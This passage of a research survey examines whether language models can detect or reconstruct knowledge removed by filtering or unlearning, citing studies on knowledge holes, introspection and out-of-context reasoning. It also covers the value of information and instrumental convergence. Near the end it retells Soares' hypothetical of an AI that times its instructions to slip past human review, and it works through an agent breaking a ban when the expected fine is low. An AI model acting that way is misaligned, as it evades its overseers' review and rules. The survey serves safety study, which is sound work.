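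Goel and colleagues propose using this leftover information to decide when a model should decline a question. The system would then abstain at the right moments, but only because a separate program was reading the model's activations. This would not show whether the model itself could use that information.

### Holes that nobody intended

Unlearning can also remove knowledge the developer wanted to keep. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) defines a *knowledge hole* as a sensible question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, although the forget set doesn't contain the answer. For example, if the forget set describes mixing two dangerous chemicals, a question about mixing ingredients in cooking might be a knowledge hole.

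Ko and colleagues tested four unlearning methods, including RMU and a version of NPO, on forget sets about drugs and weapons or about hazardous biology. Standard tests had shown little harm to general ability. The researchers instead wrote harmless questions around keywords from the forget sets, and another model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The unlearned models' answers got a 1 on 75.2% of these questions, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish.

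For questions on less closely related topics, the figure was as high as 98.7%, but this is weak evidence of how common holes are, because the researchers had trained a program to search for questions that produced bad answers and kept only the worst. The 75.2% is more informative because the researchers wrote those questions without reference to any particular unlearned model.

Researchers tried to repair the holes by adding the failed questions to the retain set, but new holes appeared, and it was hard to restore the lost knowledge while keeping the harmful knowledge out. So a developer who makes a model unlearn a subject may not know everything the model has lost.

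These unintended holes are even harder for the model to report than the intended gap. Developers can train a model to say "I don't know" about the forget set because they have a list of what it contains, but they have no such list for the holes. When a question falls into one, the model typically answers with nonsense instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

### Marks that others can read

Unlearning leaves other detectable signs. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell an unlearned model from its original. The classifier was over 90% accurate even when the prompts had nothing to do with the forgotten material, and larger unlearned models were easier to detect.

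Chen, Pal and colleagues tested two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, using hazardous-knowledge questions for the forget set and a general exam for everything else. A classifier could detect unlearning from the text of a model's answers, but the traces were clearest in the activations just before the model computes the probabilities of the next token. For RMU, they were sometimes clearer in earlier layers.

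Other researchers have asked whether the marks show what a model has forgotten. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) studied 258 models, most of which had unlearned a single question and answer. With access to a model's weights, they identified the forgotten item with up to 99% accuracy. *FUMA*, a longer account of the same study by Mou, Deepak and colleagues, reports a test in which GPT-4 saw only the unlearned models' answers and had to pick the forgotten question from five candidates. It was right 22.5% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing.

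A model's confidence doesn't reveal much either. In *Eraserhead at SVELA*, Berta and Cerquitelli trained classifiers to sort facts about fictional people by whether a model had kept them, forgotten them or never learned them. A model would have to do something close to this to know that it had forgotten a fact. Using the model's probabilities as it answered, their best classifier scored 0.33 out of 1 on a measure that weights the three groups equally, about what random guessing would score if the groups were the same size. The models were small, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, but the result suggests that forgotten and never-learned facts can be hard to tell apart from a model's output.

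These tests show that unlearning leaves detectable marks, but not that the unlearned model can detect them itself. The classifier in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* was trained on labelled examples from both the original and the unlearned model. The unlearned model's activations may have shifted in a consistent way, but it has no copy of the original to compare them with. The method that found the forgotten item with 99% accuracy also relied on examining the weights from outside, which a model doesn't do when it answers a question.

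Researchers have had some success in getting models to describe changes to their own weights. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), they trained an adapter, a small add-on to a model, that lets a fine-tuned model describe in plain language how fine-tuning changed its behaviour. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains the method. The researchers make many fine-tuned versions of one base model, write a description of what changed in each, and train a single adapter to produce those descriptions. They then attach the adapter to a version not used in training and ask that model what is different.

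An unlearned model is also a base model plus a change to its weights, so the same approach might get it to report what it has lost. But in the 2025 work, an adapter trained for one kind of change was essentially useless for another, so an adapter for unlearning would probably need its own labelled examples of models that had forgotten different things. The model would then be reporting its loss using a skill that developers had added for that purpose.

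## Can a model tell that a gap is out of place, or work out what belongs in it?

A model has to compare its ignorance of gout with the rest of what it knows to see that the gap isn't just due to gout being an obscure topic. It might then work out some of the missing knowledge. Researchers have tested this reconstruction much more often than they have tested whether a model suspects that knowledge was removed.

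### Clues in the surrounding knowledge

Filtering out the text about a subject still leaves many sentences that depend on it, including some that refer to work the model has never read. The biology model without medicine might know from a university prospectus that nurses study pharmacology, and from an obituary that a chemist won a prize for a heart drug, but be unable to say what pharmacology covers or what the chemist's work involved.

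Other sentences describe effects whose causes are missing. Rathi and Radford's filter kept text about public health, so the model could know that far fewer children die than a century ago. But the filter removed text about infectious disease, so the model would have to attribute the whole decline to things like clean water and better food, which explain only part of it.

A model may also know much less about one topic than about related ones. The biology model could describe a frog's heart in detail but run out of things to say about a human one after a sentence or two. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, found that this kind of contrast grows as models improve. They trained chess models on whole games but skipped the replies to check when adjusting the weights. These models gave lower odds to a legal escape from check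 than fully trained models did. As both kinds got better at the rest of the game, the shortfall in the odds grew about fourfold. The gap is therefore easier to notice in a better model, at least for researchers who can compare it with a fully trained one.

### How strong the suspicion should be

These clues don't prove that anyone removed anything, because rare subjects leave similar traces. Library catalogues list many works on Sanskrit grammar, for example, but few web pages explain what is in them. Bayes' theorem provides a way to weigh removal against rarity as explanations.

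The following numbers are invented. Before looking at the clues, a model gives a probability of 0.05 that developers removed a certain subject, and 0.95 that the subject is merely rare. The model expects to see the pattern of clues with probability 0.9 if developers removed the subject and 0.02 if it is merely rare. After seeing the pattern, the probability of removal is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.064 ≈ 0.70

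In other words, of 1,000 such subjects, developers removed 50, and 45 of those show the pattern. The other 950 are rare, and 19 of them show it. So 45 of the 64 subjects with the pattern are missing because of a filter.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs:

| Probability of removal before the clues | Probability of the pattern if the subject is merely rare | Probability of removal after the clues |
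|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

If a fifth of rare subjects look like this, the clues are weak evidence, and the model should still think removal unlikely.

Published accounts of filtering give later models reason to start with a higher probability that their own training data was filtered. One such account, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), studies filtering as a safeguard for models whose weights anyone can download. Its filtered models did badly on a test of hazardous biology, and the researchers checked whether the models were just less used to multiple-choice questions. After extra training on the format, the filtered model still did significantly worse than the unfiltered one, which suggests that it lacked the knowledge.

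A later model whose training text includes such papers can learn that developers remove subjects, and which ones. It would then have reason to raise its starting probability from 0.01 to 0.20 for hazardous biology, but not for sailing. In the example, that change raises the final probability from 0.31 to 0.92.

The model can't look through its training data to check. It has only its weights and whatever it writes while reasoning, so it would have to do something like the following:

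1. List things that the subject ought to cover, using the references that survive, such as the names of hospital departments.
2. Try to say something specific about each, and recognise that it can't.
3. Estimate how much a model like itself would normally know about a field of that size.
4. Compare the possible explanations: a rare subject, a recent one, a filter, unlearning, or a failure to recall something it does know.

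None of these steps requires the missing facts. Step 2 looks hardest for models like Rathi and Radford's, which invented an answer about botulism instead of recognizing that they didn't have one. Step 3 requires some knowledge of what other models can do, which a model could get only from its training text or from a user.

### Spotting what is missing from a document

Models have been surprisingly bad at noticing that something is missing from a document, even though this is easier than noticing what is missing from their own training. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers deleted, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code.

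They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision (the share of listed items that really were missing) with recall (the share of missing items that the model listed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a poem is missing ten lines and a model names eight, six of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is about 0.67. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average F1, 71.2%. No model scored above 40% on the code. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

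The same kind of model found *added* text easily. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86% on the code. The researchers suspect that models miss deletions because of attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of a text. Attention works by matching a query against a "key" attached to each token, and a deleted line has no tokens, so there is no key to match. In support of this explanation, marking each deletion with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing.

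In these tests the models could compare the two versions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed that comparison in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They studied AI systems that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note, and the second model, or judge, that checks the note against a transcript. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, where guessing would get 0.5. Across eight designs of judge, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 for additions or alterations, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

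Rewording the instructions and taking votes didn't produce usable detection. Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one did help. This method replaces the question "is anything missing?" with questions about particular facts. The best version caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and had a false alarm rate of 6.2%. Fox and colleagues point to an earlier study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be specific to models.

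In one of their cases, they deleted an examination finding from one part of a note but left a conclusion that cited it, so the clue resembled a reference to missing work. None of their methods flagged the note.

The method that worked needs a list of what should be there, and nobody supplies such a list for a knowledge gap. The biology model could make part of one from a hospital budget, which names departments such as cardiology and oncology, but it could only check for subjects whose names the filter had left in the text.

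### Noticing a change from the inside

A model might instead detect directly that something about its own processing is unusual. The closest experiments are Lindsey's tests of *concept injection*, in which Claude Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts about 20% of the time. Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about a word such as "bread", and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into it, asked whether it noticed one, and added the resulting pattern to its activations as it answered.

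A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, and reported noticing it before mentioning the word. Without the last condition, the model could have worked out the answer by reading its own output. In 100 trials with nothing injected, the released Claude models never claimed to notice anything. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

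Other groups have reproduced the effect in models whose weights are public. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into a large Qwen model and a large Llama model. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its intelligible answers and Llama in 32%, with no false alarms in a few dozen control trials. The models were much worse at naming the concept, getting at most about 14% right. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd but not what it is.

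*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the ability of Google's Gemma 3 to detect an injected disturbance to two sets of features. One set responds to the disturbance and suppresses the other, which otherwise produces the answer "no". This resembles the way Claude declines questions by default until it recognises a name. The base version of Gemma couldn't tell injections from ordinary trials. In another model, whose intermediate versions are public, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

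*Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the effect in a smaller Qwen model, with the injection limited to the first turn of the conversation. The paper looked for weaker signals in the probabilities the model gave to possible answers, which can shift even when the answer doesn't.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, dispute what these results show. In Lindsey's design, a model that only senses something unusual would answer the same way as one that senses an injection. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. A Llama and a Qwen model that had passed the original test often called these trials injections too. The models still couldn't tell the two apart when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a separate answer. The researchers couldn't run the test on Claude,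 which might do better. They claim only that passing the original test isn't evidence of introspection, not that the models lack it.

A general sense that something is unusual would still be useful for noticing knowledge gaps, but the models mostly have it only when told what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the rate of "yes" from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also tested a prompt that didn't mention injection, and with it both models detected fewer injections and raised more false alarms.

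A gap should be harder for a model to detect than an injected concept. Injecting a concept shifts the model's activations away from their normal state, but a model trained without any medical text has always lacked that knowledge, so the gap causes no such shift.

No known experiment tests whether a model infers, unprompted, that developers filtered its training data. Models do offer explanations for their gaps when asked about the missing material. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) sorts the phrases models use to decline such questions, and finds that unlearned models most often cite their training data or the scope of their knowledge. The claim "that wasn't in my training data" is false for a model that learned a fact and then unlearned it. It is probably a stock phrase from fine-tuning, not a conclusion the model reached by weighing possible explanations.

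### Inferring a fact that no document states

To fill a gap without new information, a model has to use out-of-context reasoning. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces research on this to a 2023 study by Berglund and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model on statements about an invented chatbot, such as that it speaks German. When prompted as that chatbot, the model answered in German, although its training had only described the behaviour.

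*Connecting the Dots* (2024) went further by never stating the fact. The researchers gave five cities, one of them Paris, meaningless labels such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance or direction between each labelled city and cities the model already knew, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. One distance places the city on a circle around Sydney, a second narrows this to at most two points, and a third usually determines which is correct. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so that a near neighbour wouldn't reveal the answer.

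The researchers then asked what City 50337 was, without showing the model any distances or letting it reason in writing. On average, ten fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 named the correct city 56% of the time and gave the right local food a probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the distances in the prompt without fine-tuning the model, it essentially failed. The fine-tuned models had therefore probably worked out the city during training.

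In another task, researchers fine-tuned models on individual tosses of biased coins. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 tosses. The researchers could tell which coin a model had seen in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 for GPT-4, by comparing the probabilities it gave to each bias. The models' direct answers were often wrong, but these probabilities showed that training had combined many observations that each carry little information.

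In the task most like a knowledge gap, the thing to infer had no label. The model saw inputs and outputs produced by a mixture of two arithmetic rules, with no names for the rules and no hint that there were two. It identified them poorly, though better than chance. This suggests that a label such as "City 50337" helps considerably, because the model can use it to link the pieces of evidence. A subject that a filter has thoroughly removed may have no label.

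Even with labels, the setting was favourable, because each city had about 5,000 training examples in much the same form, whereas hints about a filtered subject are scattered through text on other things. The researchers thought it unlikely that the models of the time could do this where it mattered for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all the tasks they compared, so the ability may grow with scale.

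The model also already knew Paris's location, country and food, so it only had to work out that City 50337 was Paris. If the researchers had first removed everything the model knew about Paris, the distances could still have pointed to a spot in northern France, but they couldn't have revealed the city's name or food.

### From symptoms to an explanation

To conclude that a filter caused its ignorance, a model would have to infer a cause from its effect, which philosophers call *abduction*. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Context Abduction* with three invented chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot, but never on an example of how it talks. Then they showed the model a conversation in which it seemed to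 have been answering in one of these styles, and asked the model its name.

GPT-4o inferred the right name only for the chatbot Pangolin. Seeing a conversation full of words beginning with vowels made GPT-4o less likely to name Axolotl. It was better at describing a chatbot's behaviour than at naming the chatbot.

A model faces the same kind of task when it has to work out that its training data was filtered. It has read a general description ("filtered models can't answer medical questions"), sees symptoms in its own answers, and has to conclude that the description applies to itself. GPT-4o managed this for one chatbot in three, even though the researchers had recently trained it on the descriptions and asked it directly. A filtered model would have to recall a few papers among billions of documents without being asked. Newer models may do much better.

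Some evidence suggests that models can describe what training has done to them. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* cites work by Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned to choose risky options called themselves risky when asked. But those models were describing a tendency that training had added, rather than something a filter had left out.

Out-of-context reasoning also produces false conclusions. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue from experiments on five language models that the same mechanism produces both correct and false conclusions. A model learns to associate two concepts, then applies the association to new cases even if the concepts are unrelated. Suppose that everyone in a set of training facts who lives in Lyon speaks French and, by coincidence, plays the cello. If the model is then told about a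 new resident of Lyon, it might infer that this person also speaks French and plays the cello. Only the inference about French is reasonable, but the model reached both in the same way. A conclusion that a model reaches by association therefore isn't necessarily knowledge, even if it follows from what the model has read.

### Facts that survive in their neighbours

The task is easier after unlearning, because the model often still knows facts related to the forgotten one. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu et al., 2026) gives the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley in the Harry Potter books. A model that has forgotten that they are siblings may still know that both are children of Arthur and Molly, which implies the forgotten fact.

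Wang and colleagues built a network of relations among the characters and looked for routes of this kind, meaning sets of facts that together imply a target fact. They chose the 100 targets with the most routes for each of two models, one Gemma and one Qwen, and found roughly 30 routes per target. A route is only as strong as the fact the model is least sure of, so they scored unlearning by how far it weakened that fact:

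score = 1 − (confidence in the weakest fact after unlearning / confidence in the weakest fact before)

If a model's confidence in the weakest fact falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the score is 0.75. If the model gets any fact on the route wrong, the score is 1.

When the researchers made Gemma forget only the target facts, five methods scored between 0.11 and 0.57 on average, so much of the support survived. On Qwen, four of the five scored about 0.8, so even this narrow unlearning did a lot of damage to the related facts. Making Gemma forget every supporting fact as well raised one method's score from 0.39 to nearly 1, but the model then gave the same answers as before to only 20% of questions about nearby facts, down from 93%. When Gemma forgot only enough facts to break each route the researchers had found, the score was 0.58 and 84% of the nearby answers stayed the same.

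The score measures whether a model still has the information needed for an inference, not whether it makes the inference. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, come closer to testing this by asking questions that take several steps. A model made to forget that someone was French might be asked which continent that person's country is on. Other questions require the model to eliminate alternatives, recognise a second name for the same person, or reason backwards from a consequence that didn't happen. The researchers measured forgetting as the share of the original accuracy that was lost, so a model that got 80% of questions right before unlearning and 20% after had forgotten 75%.

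The results varied widely with the type of question. After unlearning with NPO, Llama-3.1-8B lost 72% of its accuracy on direct questions but only 27% on questions that required reasoning backwards. With RMU, the same model lost just 22% on direct questions but 81% on questions that involved eliminating alternatives. Accuracy on direct questions can therefore greatly underestimate or overestimate a model's ability to work out the fact another way.

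This doesn't prove that the models rebuilt the forgotten facts. There are fewer continents than countries, so "Europe" is easier to guess than "France". An unlearned model may also still hold the original fact in a form that multi-step questions can retrieve but direct questions can't. A filtered model never held the fact, so correct answers from one would be much better evidence of reconstruction.

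### Skills learned from everything else

Marosi and Antal provide that evidence for a skill. Besides skipping the replies to check, they trained some chess models only on games without any checks. When shown the first check of a new game, these models ranked the player's actual reply first among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, almost as often as fully trained models did (68% to 71%). They had apparently learned from ordinary play what a good reply looks like.

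That could just mean that good moves in check resemble good moves elsewhere. So the researchers found pairs of positions where, of the same two moves, one is legal only on the first board and the other only on the second. A model that ignored the board would never get both right. The smallest model preferred the legal move on both boards in 65% of pairs, and a larger one in 78%, compared with 93% to 97% for fully trained models.

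The models had not learned that they had to respond to the check. A model that had skipped the replies to check during training put about half of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king were safe, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. In effect, it ignored the check, much as Rathi and Radford's filtered models answered medical questions with everyday advice.

Once the researchers restored the missing training signal, these models reached the target level of skill with less than 1% of the data that a new model needed, or 3% to 7.5% counting the steps needed to restart training. To check that the models hadn't just become faster learners, the researchers also taught them an equally hard rule with the move labels shuffled. That took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as the real rule, so most of the missing skill was already in place.

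A small chess model that learned one part of the missing rule about answering check didn't learn the rest. A knight's check can't be blocked, so the only legal replies are to move the king or capture the knight. After the model was trained on about 3,000 examples of replies to knight checks, its probability of a legal reply to such checks rose from 0.57 to 0.90. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, its probability of a legal reply fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.35.

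Chess is a favourable case because the rules of check follow from how the pieces move and capture. Some of medicine is like this. A model that understands circulation in frogs could work out that a blocked artery starves the muscle beyond it. But nothing in biology implies the brand name of a painkiller or the age at which a country offers a screening test, so the model would have to learn those from an outside source.

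## When does a goal give a system reason to fill a gap?

A model that can't work out the brand name of a painkiller could look it up if it had a search tool, but whether it has a reason to depends on its goal. Decision theorists measure the strength of such a reason by the value of information, and some writers on AI safety argue that information is useful for almost any goal. The mathematics shows that an ideal reasoner never expects to do worse by taking free information. But filling a particular gap may not be worth the effort, and a system that has never thought of a subject may put no value on learning about it.

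### What a piece of information is worth

In 1966 the engineer Ronald Howard asked what a company bidding for a contract should pay a clairvoyant to reveal something it didn't know, such as the lowest bid a competitor would make. His answer was the difference between what the company could expect to earn with the information and without it.

Suppose an agent is buying burn dressings for a factory. Supplier A would save the factory $10,000 if its dressings pass a safety inspection, which has a probability of 0.6, and nothing if they fail. Supplier B would save $5,000 for certain. With no further information, the agent should choose A, which saves $6,000 on average. If it could read the inspection report first, it would choose A when the dressings passed and B when they failed, for an average saving of

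0.6 × $10,000 + 0.4 × $5,000 = $8,000

The report is therefore worth up to $2,000. In general, if the possible findings are E₁ to Eₜ,

value of information = Σₖ P(Eₖ) × (best expected payoff given Eₖ) − (best expected payoff now)

If supplier B withdrew its discount, the same report would be worth nothing, because the agent could do no better than choose A whatever the report contained.

The formula also applies to a subject the agent hasn't explored. Suppose it knows no medicine and thinks there is a 0.1 chance that a medical handbook describes a treatment that would save the factory $20,000. Otherwise the handbook would offer nothing better than the two suppliers. If the agent reads the handbook but not the inspection report, it can expect to save

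0.1 × $20,000 + 0.9 × $6,000 = $7,400

The handbook is worth up to $1,400. If the hour spent reading it cost the factory $700, the agent should read it whenever it estimates more than a 0.05 chance of finding the better treatment.

### Why free information never hurts on average

The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in a three-page note in 1967. Torsell explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A racehorse has one probability of winning given only its jockey's name, and another given the name and much more information. The puzzle is why a gambler should prefer the probability based on more evidence if each is correct relative to its own evidence.

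Good answered that a rational gambler who can get more evidence for free never expects to do worse by using it. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had reached a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a version of the argument in 1931.

The factory example shows how the proof works. Each cell below is a supplier's saving multiplied by the probability of that inspection result.

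| | Dressings pass | Dressings fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | $6,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
| Supplier B | $3,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Best in each column | $6,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |

Without the report, the agent has to choose one row for both columns, but with it, the agent can choose the best cell in each column. That cell is never smaller than the one from any fixed row, so the total can't be smaller either. The total is larger whenever some finding with a positive probability would make another choice better than the agent's original one.

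Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, and Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, set out what the theorem assumes:

- The information costs nothing in money, time or missed opportunities.
- Getting it doesn't affect the events on which the payoffs depend.
- The agent learns which one of a set of possible findings is true, and exactly one of them is.
- It updates its probabilities by the standard Bayesian rule.
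- It chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, meaning the highest average value to it, weighted by probability.

The theorem is about averages, so true information can still lead to a worse result. In Pettigrew's example, someone thinks that sunny, windy and rainy weather are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 units to her, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. She would stay in, because going out is worth only 7 on average. If she then learns that it isn't raining, going out is worth 10 on average, so she goes. If it turns out to be windy, she gets 6 instead of 8. Finding out whether it was raining was still a good idea, because beforehand it raised her expected payoff from 8 to about 9.3.

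Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail when observation is inexact. They imagine a clock with one hand and 60 unmarked positions, which a person can read only to within one position. She can bet that the hand is on an odd position or that it is on an even one, with or without looking first. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. If the hand is at 52, she can tell from a glance only that it is at 51, 52 or 53. Two of these are odd, so she buys the odd bet and loses. She buys the losing bet wherever the hand is, so she is better off not looking.

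The example depends on the disputed assumption that she can't tell exactly which three positions her glance left open. If she could, she would know that the hand was on the middle one. Ahmed and Salow's other counterexample is an agent that dislikes variation in its results more than expected utility theory allows. Neither case gives an ordinary agent much reason to avoid a web search.

### Is information useful for almost any goal?

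Good's theorem holds whatever the agent values, which suggests that systems with very different goals would all seek information. Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving systems would develop drives to protect themselves and acquire resources, where a "drive" is a tendency that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates the idea with a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. Money would buy it chess books and tutors, and more computing power would improve its play. Omohundro expects such systems to acquire information too, by trading, spying, breaking in or using better sensors.

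Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the best-known form of the argument. Its *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that certain intermediate goals would help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One is cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning leads to better decisions. Bostrom says agents will tend to value "many kinds of information" for similar reasons, but adds that information has no value to an agent that knows the information will never affect its decisions.

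The philosopher Gallow argues that the thesis does not distinguish what would be useful to have from what would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but trying to become one would take too much time and would probably fail. Whether it is rational to pursue something also depends on the drawbacks, the risks and the alternatives. Gallow doubts that the drawbacks must be small for a very intelligent system, because what counts as a drawback depends on the system's desires.

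To test the thesis, Gallow assumed that a system's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Such a system is equally likely to prefer either option in any single choice between two. Gallow found no general tendency toward cognitive enhancement, although a system that sticks to its plans is more likely to take paths that leave it more choices later.

The result for single choices doesn't much weaken the case for seeking information, because information is useful for the choices that come after it, and a single choice has none after it. Gallow's finding about sequences may even support the case. Without the inspection report, the factory's agent has two plans, to buy from A or to buy from B. With the report, it has four: buy from A either way, buy from B either way, buy from A if the dressings pass and from B if they fail, or the reverse. Other things being equal, a tendency to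 keep more plans open would seem to favour reading the report.

Random desires are also a poor model of systems that developers train for particular tasks. Gallow raises this point but sets it aside. For a trained system, the useful question is what knowledge would help it achieve its own goal.

### Where the reason runs out

A goal gives an agent no reason to fill a gap if nothing it might learn would change its choice, even if the information would change its beliefs. Ahmed and Salow discuss a bet that pays a dollar if a horse wins and loses a dollar if it doesn't. Suppose a tipster's forecast would move a gambler's probability of a win to either 0.7 or 0.6. The gambler would bet in both cases, so the tip is worth nothing.

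An agent may also get the benefit of information without learning it. Ahmed and Salow point out that the benefit comes from making the choice depend on the facts. The factory's agent could instruct a purchasing program to order from A if the dressings pass inspection and from B otherwise, and expect to save the full $8,000 without finding out the result. Bostrom makes a related point about expert advice. If a nurse can choose the dressings, the agent has little reason to study wound care, and its gap can last indefinitely without harming its work.

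Searching also uses resources. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain because it no longer needs to process much information.

An agent that cares only about the consequences of breaking a ban weighs the expected penalty against the benefit. Suppose reading the handbook is forbidden, and the agent has a 0.1 chance of being caught, in which case the factory would be fined $10,000. The expected fine is $1,000, less than the handbook's value of $1,400, so the agent would read it. A fine of $20,000 would deter it. An agent whose goal includes obeying the rule would behave differently, because it would count the violation itself as a loss. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous partly because nothing in its goal counts against breaking into computers.

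How long the agent expects to keep working matters more for a missing subject than for an ordinary unknown. Suppose the factory makes the same purchase n times, and A's dressings either pass every time or fail every time. The agent can try A once and switch to B if the dressings fail. The table shows what each source of information is worth at the start if the agent can't use the other.

| Number of purchases | Value of the inspection report | Value of the handbook |
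|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $1,400 |
| 10 | $2,000 | $12,200 |
| 100 | $2,000 | $120,200 |

However many purchases the agent makes, the report saves it only one failed purchase. But buying from A and B would never reveal a treatment that appears only in the handbook, so the handbook's value grows by $1,200 with each purchase. If reading the handbook cost $5,000, an agent with three purchases to make should skip it, and one with ten should read it. At the other extreme, Gallow imagines a system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to improve its own thinking first, because that would delay the delivery.

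An agent sometimes does better by not knowing something. Bostrom mentions goals that involve ignorance, and cases in which other agents can see what an agent knows. For example, an employee whom thieves might threaten is safer if everyone can see that he doesn't know the code to the safe.

Gallow describes a stranger case, in which a system that wants only paperclips will later choose whether to hand one over. An infallible predictor has already given the system 100 paperclips if it predicted that the system would hand one over, and none if it predicted otherwise. The system can now give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction.

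If the system learns the prediction, the 100 paperclips are either already there or not, and handing one over only loses a paperclip. So it will refuse, and the predictor, having foreseen this, will have given it nothing. If the system instead gives up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant, and follows a theory on which it chooses whatever it would be gladdest to learn it had chosen, it will hand over the paperclip, because doing so is a sign that it received the 100. It then ends up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9 paperclips instead of none. A system that could bind itself in advance to handing one over wouldn't need to give up the 90 and would end up with 99.

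Schwarz examines where Good's proof fails in a similar puzzle. The proof weights each finding by how likely the agent now thinks it is. If the agent expects to decline the information, and good fortune is likely only because it will decline, those weights don't apply if it looks. Wheeler holds that apparent exceptions to Good's principle always involve a hidden loss from learning. This fits the paperclip case, where learning the prediction leaves the system unable to make the rewarding choice.

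An agent that has never thought of a subject has no options involving it, so it calculates that exploring the subject has zero value, however useful the subject would be. Ahmed and Salow mention earlier work by the economist John Geanakoplos, in which failures of imagination are among the flaws that can make Good's theorem fail. The factory's agent avoided calculating a zero value only because it reserved a 0.1 chance for a treatment it couldn't describe.

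### General habits and blocked thoughts

A system might also reach missing knowledge without estimating what that knowledge is worth. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares gives a reason to expect this in an argument he calls "deep deceptiveness". He argues that if developers train a system to shy away from certain thoughts, its general problem-solving habits will tend to lead it around the obstruction.

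Soares imagines an AI system that sends experiments to a biology lab for people to carry out. Its developers have trained it to break off any line of thought that leads toward deceiving them. The system finds that long, unfamiliar instructions cause delays. The delays happen because people are reviewing the instructions, but the system's reasoning about how to avoid them keeps stopping, because avoiding review would be deceptive.

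The system then restates the problem as an abstract network of points and connections, a technique that has worked on other problems, and searches for a solution in that form. Its training hasn't taught it to recognise deception there. The solution it finds is to send the long instructions on a particular weekday, after a dozen small requests.

The system translates the solution back into ordinary terms and finds that every step makes sense, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why its reasoning kept stopping. It investigates the interruptions and discovers that its thinking fails on certain topics.

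No single step in the story is deceptive. Restating a problem and investigating an unexplained failure are useful habits, and training them away would damage the system's ability to solve problems. Soares argues that deceiving the operators would help with the system's task, and that a good problem-solver tends to find whatever helps. A system might learn a missing subject in the same way. An agent that habitually looks up unfamiliar words and traces the causes of failed steps could end up reading about infections because a first-aid order went wrong, without aiming to fill a gap in its knowledge.

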